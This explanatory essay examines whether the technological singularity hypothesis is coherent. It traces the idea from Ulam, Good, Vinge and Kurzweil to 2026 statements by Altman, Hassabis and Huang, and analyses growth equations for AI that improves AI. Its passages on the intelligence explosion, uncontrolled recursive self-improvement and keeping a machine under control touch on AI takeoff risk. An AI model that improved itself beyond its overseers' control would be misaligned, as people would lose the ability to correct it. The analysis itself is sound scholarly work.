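# The technological singularity: whether the hypothesis is coherent, and whether it needs superintelligence or only human-level AI

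## What people have meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes the world so fast, or so deeply, that human affairs no longer run as they did before. Artificial intelligence (AI) is central to most versions of the idea. The versions agree on little else, and their differences matter more now that prominent people say the period has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In his introduction to the text of the lecture, he called it evident that we are in the early stages of the singularity (Clark, *In which I tell the IMF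 the Singularity has begun*, 2026). Judging either claim requires knowing which version of the singularity the speaker means.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed the obituary in May 1958. In one sentence of his draft, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam gave no cause or date, and he did not mention thinking machines. He was paraphrasing the conversation, so we can't tell from the sentence which of the two men chose the word.

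*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea of a singularity back further, to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalized the doubling rate of coal output into a "Law of Acceleration." Five years later, Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought that once people had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and for a little more money one with that of a "baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development of science at this stage, meaning far faster than ever before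 in any science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Good (1965) gave the better-known version three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society in an unimaginable way.

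In Good's 1965 version, the explosion begins with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, whereas in his 1962 version it begins with a machine that has something like the intelligence of a very gifted person. The 1962 essay also considers the possibility, which Good thought unlikely, that machine intelligence has a ceiling. In that case, he wrote, we might have to be content with machines that are "merely fantastically useful", though even these would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading methods.

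Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word. He wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983, but people cite his paper for a NASA symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). In it he expected technology to create "entities with greater than human intelligence". He listed four routes to them: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale.

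Vinge used an analogy to argue that the change would be large. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can simulate a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run those simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the animals. He called the event a singularity because it is the point where we have to discard our models of the world and "a new reality rules".

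Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity. He quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, we would get a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. In the scenario he sketched, hardware becomes very powerful, but improvement levels off because nobody can automate the design work, and the result is a golden age and an end of progress. By his definition, a world transformed by machines that only match people has not gone through a singularity. But he also wrote that if we can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that we can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. He treated this claim as nearly obvious and moved on, although much depends on it.

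Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of dog time would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation was based on the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what follows a singularity.

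The inventor Ray Kurzweil then turned the idea into a dated forecast. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". In his account, the power of information technology doubles about every year, and the rate at which one basic technical approach replaces another doubles every decade. He attributed this growth to what he called the law of accelerating returns. Evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of each stage to build the next, he argued, so the next comes sooner. Success also attracts money, which raises the growth rate itself. Any single technology levels off eventually, but, as Fisher and Severini explain his view, a faster-growing one then replaces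 it.

Kurzweil's most quoted number, on the order of twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century, follows from the second doubling. It measures progress in years at the pace of the year 2000. If each decade of the century runs at twice the pace of the one before, the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that pace. Ten years at each of those rates add up to 20,460 years of progress. The same calculation run backwards gives about twenty years for the whole of the twentieth century. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends on whether "the rate of paradigm shift" is a measurable quantity and whether it keeps doubling.

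In the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called human-level AI "just the precursor" and expected the hardware and software for it by the end of the 2020s. Machines with access to their own design would then improve themselves in ever quicker cycles, until unenhanced people could no longer follow. He set the date of the singularity at 2045, and estimated that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. In his account people merge with their machines, rather than being left behind as in Good's, and he still calls the resulting world human. He also insisted that growth would stay finite and only look vertical to people who had not merged, so he did not mean "singularity" in its mathematical sense.

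Kurzweil presented his account of the singularity as a development of von Neumann's idea. He took von Neumann's remark to mean that progress is exponential, but Ulam, who reported it, wrote only that progress accelerates.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people often mixed these ideas together, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose research group was one of the first to worry about superintelligence. In an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, he sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

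| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | People expect about as much change as they have already lived through. But technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can say with fair precision when new technologies, AI among them, will arrive. | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
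| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you must be at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. Technology that makes minds smarter than the smartest humans closes a loop. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superintelligence before it hits physical limits. | Good, Yudkowsky |

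The unpredictability claim rests on an analogy with chess. To know where the program Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The "more than one" in the explosion claim comes from nuclear fission, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off fewer than one other on average and grows if it sets off more than one.

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another and that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He also criticized an older definition, from an FAQ written by futurists who called themselves Extropians, which made the singularity the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He objected that this was not yet a thesis, because it had no premises and no consequences.

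The schools are less distinct in the texts behind them. Vinge, the only advocate in the event-horizon row, based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware, which is accelerating change, and expected rapid progress because minds would build better minds, which is an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil also borrowed the black hole's event horizon, but he argued that we can have meaningful insights into what lies ahead, just as physicists have learned a lot about black holes without going into one. Clark's recent lecture takes its title from the event horizon, yet he urged his audience to use foresight, which would be useless if the strong event-horizon claim were true.

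The term has more than these three meanings. Fisher and Severini cite a survey in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found nine overlapping conceptions. People who work on AI safety have largely stopped using the word, according to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the subject. A more common term among them is "takeoff", the passage to superintelligence, which is called hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual.

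### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Forecasters now usually write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than ultraintelligent machines, but AGI has no agreed definition either. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The review also lists a related term from expert surveys, high-level machine intelligence, for systems that match or beat a typical person in most professions. It describes a psychological approach as well, which splits general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapts tests made for people.

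Some disputes about AGI depend on these differences in definition. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, on the grounds that Anthropic's model codes about as well as the company's top engineers. It adds that many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models, which makes agreement harder.

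From here on, AGI means AI that can do the work people can do, at a competitive cost. The definition includes cost because an AI that kept accounts perfectly, but for a thousand times an accountant's salary, would not change accounting. Writers differ on whether "work" includes physical tasks such as bricklaying, which an AI would need a robot to do.

Transformative AI is a different sort of concept. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and wanted a term for what AI does to the world, whatever its resemblance to a human mind. Roughly, he defined it as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the industrial or the agricultural revolution. Since that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of these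 descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

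In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser set a high bar for the term and explained that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

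Karnofsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". This idea descends from Good's ultraintelligent machine and from the superhuman intelligence that Vinge thought a singularity required.

AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects, and neither entails superintelligence. AI systems that did every job exactly as well as a competent professional, for less than the professional's wage, would be AGI without greatly exceeding human performance in anything but price. An AI that was good only at reading the scientific literature and proposing experiments might lack most of the abilities of a ten-year-old, but it would be transformative if it sped up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky gave nearly this example. *The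 Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise presents "transformative AI" as a term that allows for transformative effects without human-level cognition.

Two of the three descriptions in the detailed definition concern what a system can do, so a system that could do half the world's paid work would qualify even if nobody ever used it. The rough definition requires the transition to happen. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but the rough one is the better one to use when asking whether society would be remade. Transformative AGI therefore means AGI whose effects reach the scale of that transition, whether or not it is smarter than the best people.

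AGI might still lead to superintelligence, perhaps quickly, but that is a causal prediction and needs a separate argument. Karnofsky himself expected that AI broad enough to do most jobs would far surpass people in some domains.

Any prediction of a singularity raises two questions. The first is whether the prediction is consistent and could turn out true or false. The second is whether it requires machines far more capable than any human, as Vinge held, or only extremely useful ones.

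## Conceptual analysis: whether the definitions state a consistent and testable claim

When critics call the singularity incoherent, they may mean one of three things. The claim might contradict itself, as "there is a largest whole number" does. It might name no definite quantity. For example, "progress is speeding up" can't be checked, even if it is true, until someone specifies what is speeding up and how to measure it. Or the claim might be untestable, meaning that no observation could count against it. A claim can have one of these faults without the others.

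The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2010) raised most of these issues as questions for a conference in Munich. He asked what exactly the singularity hypothesis claims, whether anyone could refute it, and what, if anything, is accelerating. He also asked whether a singularity would be a sharp break, like a phase transition in physics, or a more gradual process, and whether "singularity" is the right word. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor, Søraker and colleagues, 2012) then collected essays by supporters and skeptics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad takes a useful schema from that volume. He says that to state a singularity hypothesis, one has to name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

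Here is the schema filled in for Yudkowsky's three schools and for transformative AGI.

| Version | Quantity | How it grows | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Power of information technology; rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones | Doubles about every year; doubles every decade | Human life is irreversibly transformed, around 2045 |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Intelligence of the smartest minds | Passes the human level, then rises on ever shorter time scales | People's models of the world stop working |
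| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | General intelligence of machines | Each improvement sets off more than one other | Machines leave human intelligence far behind |
| Transformative AGI | Share of human work that AI can do at a competitive cost | Any pattern will do | A transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution |

Transformative AGI fits the schema badly because it doesn't require acceleration. If the share of work that AI can do rose by the same few percentage points every year, it would still eventually transform society, which would be a singularity in the broad sense but not in Eden's.

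"Accelerating" is ambiguous, as Thorstad points out. Growth accelerates in absolute terms if each year adds more than the year before, but in relative terms only if the percentage rate rises. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in absolute terms, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 20. Both calculations assume a scale on which a thousandfold increase in intelligence is meaningful, and growth that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another.

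Kurzweil's version passes the three tests better than its reputation suggests. A quantity can double every year and stay finite without contradiction. Computing power per dollar has a unit, and he gave dates, so his predictions can turn out to be wrong. The rate at which technical approaches replace one another is a much worse measure, because someone has to decide what counts as a new approach. "Irreversibly transformed" is also loose, since writing and farming permanently transformed human life too. The sentence that Ulam reported is consistent but even looser, because it has no date and no quantity beyond "progress".

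The definition of transformative AGI is vague about what counts as "comparable to the Industrial Revolution". People will argue about borderline cases, but historians have data on how that revolution changed incomes, energy use and life expectancy, so we could recognize when AI's effects clearly matched it or clearly fell short. The other two versions have deeper problems. The event horizon version may contradict itself, and the intelligence explosion version depends on a quantity that may not exist.

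### The event horizon

Yudkowsky remarked that the strong claims tend to contradict one another, which is easiest to see from Kurzweil's dates. His forecasts run to 2045, well past his date for human-level AI. If smarter minds make the future absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know anything about 2045, including whether computing will still be on its curve. Someone who believes in smooth curves can use them to forecast when the horizon will arrive, much as Vinge did with hardware, but can't use them to forecast anything after it. The explosion claim also conflicts with the horizon, because predicting that machines will keep improving themselves until they hit physical limits means predicting a great deal about what happens after the horizon.

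The strong event-horizon claim is also hard to reconcile with the core claim. If the future is absolutely unpredictable, we can't rule out that people will carry on much as they do now. But the core claim, that the future will differ in kind, rules that out, as does Vinge's line that "a new reality rules". The chess analogy doesn't support absolute unpredictability either, because a club player who has no idea where Deep Blue will move can still be confident that it will win.

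Without "absolutely", the claim is only that forecasts will get much worse, and it isn't obvious that this would be an event. A black hole's event horizon is a definite surface that a distant observer can't shift by moving, whereas a sailor's horizon is the limit of what can be seen from the deck and moves with the ship. History looks more like the sailor's case. Few people in the 1440s could have described a society in which nearly everyone reads, and few in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution, but those who lived through these changes did not notice crossing a boundary.

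One objection is that if unpredictability is enough, the stock market and the weather are singularities too. Defenders reply that we can predict a lot about both. Investors know roughly how much shares tend to rise over decades, and climate scientists' predictions of warming differ by only a few degrees. But we can't even say whether there would be people in a world run by superhuman minds. I think the reply works, but it makes the event horizon a matter of degree, so the claim needs a measure of unpredictability.

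One possible measure of predictability is how far ahead forecasts beat a naive guess, such as that next year will resemble this one. If that span fell from decades to weeks within a few years and stayed there, the singularity could fairly be called an event. If it shrank gradually over centuries, or recovered as people got used to the new conditions, the limit on prediction would be more like a sailor's horizon, which moves with the observer. This measure makes the claim testable, provided people survive to score the forecasts.

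Such a limit would also depend on who is forecasting. Altman relied on this, perhaps without meaning to, in a podcast interview in December 2026. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wants a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because he thinks people should remain able to "make good predictions about the future". Altman added that the cap need not last forever, because people will get smarter. On this view, the horizon is a gap between human and AI ability, and it has no fixed date because people could push it back by improving themselves or slowing the machines down.

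### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Thorstad writes that Good's argument is most naturally read as assuming that there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence and that it applies to machines. He notes that commentators such as Prinz and Nunn doubt the concept is sound, but he grants it for the sake of argument because he thinks the case against rapid growth is strong enough without that doubt. But in response to the claim that the intelligence of AI systems grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, he asks which notion of intelligence would make that figure both true and relevant.

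Thorstad cites the advocates Loosemore and Goertzel, whose minimum target is a machine two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. It's hard to say what a mind a hundred times as intelligent as a person would be like. IQ scores don't help, because they rank people against other people, and a score of 200 doesn't represent twice as much of anything as a score of 100.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but zoologists have no such ranking. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much less capable in most other ways. Pocket calculators are far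 better than people at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce a great variety of alien minds, more like the diversification of animals in the Cambrian explosion than a nuclear explosion.

Kelly also asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and they agreed that they had no metric for it. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, so exponential progress in those inputs adds levels at a linear pace. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion. His essay is older than today's language models, and his report that AI was not improving quickly is out of date. The lack of a metric is a more lasting problem, because tests measure performance on particular tasks and there is no agreed way to weigh skill at one task against skill at another.

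But "meaningless" is too strong, because some pairs of minds can be ranked even if most cannot. If one system beats another on every test anyone cares to set, it is smarter however we weigh the tests. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine, and Bostrom a superintelligence, by this kind of superiority. Kelly predicts that no single entity will do everything better than we do. He may be right, but his prediction can be true or false only if the idea of such an entity makes sense.

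Knowing that one system is better than another at everything does not give us a growth rate. If system B beats system A at everything, and C beats B, we still can't tell whether the step from B to C was larger than the step from A to B, and an intelligence explosion is a claim about the size of the steps.

The best answer to this is the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 argument that the explosion doesn't require general intelligence, a possibility that Thorstad mentions in a footnote. It is enough that systems with more of some capacity are correspondingly better at making systems with still more of it, and that other capacities we care about rise with it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. We could measure it by how long a system takes to achieve a given improvement, without mentioning intelligence. Kelly's own catalogue of possible minds includes a mind that can create a greater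 mind, which can create a greater one, and so on.

Chalmers's approach turns a dispute about concepts into two questions of fact: whether any capacity amplifies itself strongly enough, and whether other abilities increase with it. A machine might become extremely good at AI research and remain mediocre at medicine, engineering and politics. That would be an explosion in one skill without the discontinuity in human history that Eden's schema requires.

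A further objection comes from economics. Modern economies rely on extreme specialization, so one might expect specialized machines to outcompete any general one. The evidence so far is mixed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an audience at Stanford that the company's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialized system. But companies now also sell general-purpose models that write software and help with mathematics, which we would not expect if the objection were right.

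The objection also matters less if the thing that improves is a group. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, think that AGI may arrive as societies of AI agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model, and that the next intelligence explosion will be social. In that case, the thing to measure is what the group can do rather than the intelligence of a single machine, and Chalmers's argument would work just as well with that measure.

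### Whether anything about it is singular

Some critics accept that computers help to improve computers but reject the rest of the hypothesis. They point out that engineers have used software to design better hardware and software since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, and this has not produced a singularity. They also argue that growth that looks exponential eventually turns into an S-curve as it approaches some limit. And they find the name odd if the singularity is a period rather than a moment, as several of its supporters now say.

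These are good reasons to dislike the word, but they don't show that the claims are false, so Eden was right to ask about the word and about refutation separately. An S-curve has the same shape whether it levels off at ten times today's capability or at a million times, but the world would remain recognizable only in the first case.

A trilemma from 2023 is a stricter version of the complaint about the word: people who expect a singularity must be using the term literally, metaphorically or without meaning.

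- Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a function blows up, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. General relativity gives infinite density at the center of a black hole, and a rough formula for water circling a drain gives infinite speed at the exact middle. Physicists treat such results as signs that the theory has left something out, so a literal singularity will probably never happen.
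- Taken metaphorically, the term stands for very rapid exponential growth. The data can't establish that this growth will continue, because the early part of an S-curve fits them equally well.
- If the term has no meaning, neither do the forecasts that contain it, and they amount to pseudoscience.

The proposed remedy is to drop the concept. The argument succeeds against anyone who expects growth to become literally infinite, but few do. Kurzweil insisted that growth stays finite, and Chalmers accepted that physics would stop the process at some point.

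The trilemma is weakest in the metaphorical case. If the same data fit two rival curves, we don't yet know which is right. That objection concerns the evidence and presupposes that the forecast has content, since otherwise there would be nothing for the data to settle. The argument also assumes that the metaphor could stand only for exponential growth, which transformative AGI doesn't require. Even the trilemma's defender grants that machines with superhuman intelligence might still arrive after we have given up the word "singularity".

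### Altman, Hassabis and Huang in 2026

Three heads of AI companies talked about the singularity in 2026, and what would make each of their remarks true depends on the definition. Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that we are at the "foothills" of the singularity. In July, Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News explained as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. By December he had apparently retreated from this, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, quotes him as saying that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed such talk in July.

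| Version | "In" it (Altman, July) | "On the eve" (Altman, December) | "Foothills" (Hassabis) | Huang's dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology has already transformed human life for good | The transformation is about to start | The curves are rising, and the steep part is years off | The curves flatten before life is transformed |
| Event horizon | Forecasts of the near future already fail | Forecasts still work but will soon fail | The span of useful forecasts is shrinking | Forecasts go on working about as well as now |
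| Intelligence explosion | AI builds better AI, and each round yields more than the last | AI is almost able to do this | AI helps with research that people still drive | Each round yields less, or people control the pace |
| Transformative AGI | AGI exists and has changed society as much as industry did | AGI and its effects are close | AGI is a few years away, and its effects will follow | AI changes society no more than other recent technologies |

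If the singularity means an intelligence explosion, Altman's two remarks can't both be true unless the explosion began and then stopped. In December he described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, as a button that people had yet to push. Sanders reports that Altman was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if they did. By that account the July remark was premature, at least as ABC News understood it. Perhaps Altman changed his mind, but it seems likelier that he was using the word "singularity" loosely, since he described the July moment only as the one he and others used to talk about at the lunch table.

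In his December forecast, according to Stanciuc, Altman expects the next generation of models, given enough computing power, to invent things that were impossible to invent before, from new chips to space elevators or nanobots. He said the order would probably be "very unpredictable", but the trend seemed certain. This combines some accelerating change with a mild event horizon, and the two are consistent, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which. The forecast doesn't include a date. Sanders notes that Altman would not make a confident prediction about 2029, and that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

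Hassabis was more definite. In an interview a few hours after his speech, he said that to him the term "means the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). If so, we are in the singularity by definition and can't be in its foothills. He gave a better definition at Stanford that week. In the transcript that McDowell (2026) introduces, he describes the singularity as the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expects in 2030, give or take a year. He added that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century.

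Hassabis's prediction is that transformative AGI will arrive by a given date, which could turn out false. He multiplies ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution by ten times the speed to get a hundred times. That figure makes sense as impact per year, provided that impact has a defined unit. The prediction doesn't require machines to become far more intelligent than people.

Huang's dismissal is the hardest to interpret. In TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026), he suggests that people who speculate about the singularity often do so to seem intellectually superior. He could be right about their motives even if they are right about the singularity. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he makes substantive denials, calling it "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs, but a singularity in the broad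 sense requires neither outcome.

Yet Huang accepts much of what others mean by the word. In September he declared that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as his third announcement of AGI. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a benchmark he left out in September. At a conference that month, he called recursive self-improvement a set of reasonable engineering ideas that companies can control by testing each product before release (龙, 2026, *黄仁勋发声*). He also said that superintelligence had arrived in narrow fields. He explained that a self-driving car doesn't need to make an omelette, and that it has a tenth of the accidents that human drivers do.

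Huang believes that AGI is here, that AI can improve AI, and that some machines far outperform people at particular jobs. If the singularity is the era around the arrival of AGI, as Hassabis says, then by Huang's account we are in it. Huang is consistent only if the singularity he rejects is a runaway explosion, or a transformation of society on the scale Hassabis expects.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, has a test for economic transformation that doesn't depend on wording. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth by a percentage point, he told Roytburg, inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise by roughly a point. Those rates have climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Halperin's verdict on the next five years was "Not the singularity. Not yet." The test measures what investors expect, and they could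 be wrong. It also works only if a transformation would show up as growth. Altman said in December that AI would make things so cheap that GDP might fall while people's lives got much better. Anyone who believes that should say in advance which other measure ought to change, because otherwise it would be hard to tell whether the transformation had happened.

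## Mathematical models: when growth reaches infinity in a finite time

In mathematics, a singularity can be a date by which some quantity has grown past every finite value. Very simple equations for AI that improves AI contain such dates. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked out what produces these singularities. He found that they are harder to get than the usual models imply, and that growth can be extraordinarily fast without one.

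### Feedback in one equation

Let A stand for how capable AI systems are, on some scale to be chosen later. If AI helps with AI research, the speed at which A rises depends on A itself. In the simplest case the two are proportional:

dA/dt = kA

The left side is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant. Money at compound interest obeys this equation, and the result is exponential growth. To allow for stronger or weaker feedback, economists raise A to a power r:

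dA/dt = kA^r

Doubling A doubles the speed of progress if r is 1, more than doubles it if r is above 1, and less than doubles it if r is below 1.

Growing from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of growing from 1 to 2, but at 2^r times the speed, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The times 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

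In the table below, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 0.693 a year, which would double A every year if the rate stayed constant.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long as the last | 1,441 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 88 years | Never |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.4 years | 7.2 years |
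| 2 | Half as long | 1.44 years | 1.44 years |

Growth with r above 1 is hyperbolic. The exact solution, for A starting at 1, is

A = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1))

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), when A becomes infinite. For r = 2, A goes from a thousand times its starting value to infinity in about 13 hours, so the last two entries in that row look the same.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) pointed out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that growth still reaches infinity in a finite time when r is only slightly above 1, though the date is far in the future. At r = 1.01, growth reaches infinity after 144 years. The thousandfold rise takes 9.6 years, compared with 10 for an ordinary exponential, so it would take very good data to tell the two apart.

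Ord explains how economists arrive at such an equation for AI research. In their models, ideas come faster when there are more researchers. The exponent λ describes how much the extra researchers add, and it is below 1 if they mostly duplicate one another's work. The number β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would be slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, making them more efficient also means that more researchers can run on the same chips. A then represents both the stock of ideas and the size of the workforce, and r is 1 + λ − β.

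Growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β, and at least one published estimate is too uncertain to show whether it is. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links feedback loops across several research sectors, and its simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Ord adds that A in his version of the equation measures how cheaply AI runs. Strictly speaking, the equation describes an explosion of labor, and there is still no model of an intelligence explosion.

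### Super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite

Economists use a power of A because it is convenient, and nothing guarantees that real feedback has that form. Ord therefore replaced it with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A). When capability stands at A, it climbs f(A) units a year, so a further small step dA takes dA/f(A) years. The time for the entire climb from the starting value A₀ is the sum of those steps:

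T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity, at time T, if and only if this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that f must stay positive as A increases, since otherwise A stops growing. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, from November 2025, also uses this kind of integral as the test for AI, under its usual mathematical name, the Osgood condition.

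Growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time when dA/dt is a power of A, but not when it is some other functions of A. If dA/dt = A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so the number of digits in A multiplies by the same factor each year. A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it always stays finite because the integral of 1/(A log A) out to infinity is infinite.

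Moravec used a variant, kA(1 + log A). If it starts from the same point as the table, with A = 1 and growing at 0.693 a year, A rises a thousandfold in 3 years, compared with 5.4 years for r = 1.2. After seven years, A has 56 digits, while the r = 1.2 curve has risen about 44 million-fold. Yet the r = 1.2 curve reaches infinity eleven weeks later, and Moravec's never does. A model with a singularity can therefore be much slower to reach every level of capability that anyone would care about.

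Moravec found that squaring the log factor brings the singularity back, so only a narrow range of growth rates lies between exponential and singular growth. Ord still considers A log A plausible for AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the number of colleagues, their combined productivity grows as A log A. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had defended the same equation in 2003, because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". But almost any extra friction would push growth out of this range, and Ord would have treated the case as a footnote if the equations had not also left out the time that improvement takes.

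### Improvement in rounds

A differential equation treats each tiny gain as speeding up research the instant it occurs. In practice, a lab trains a system, the system helps with research, and the results go into the next system. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous model to work well, but in AI research a step can take months or years.

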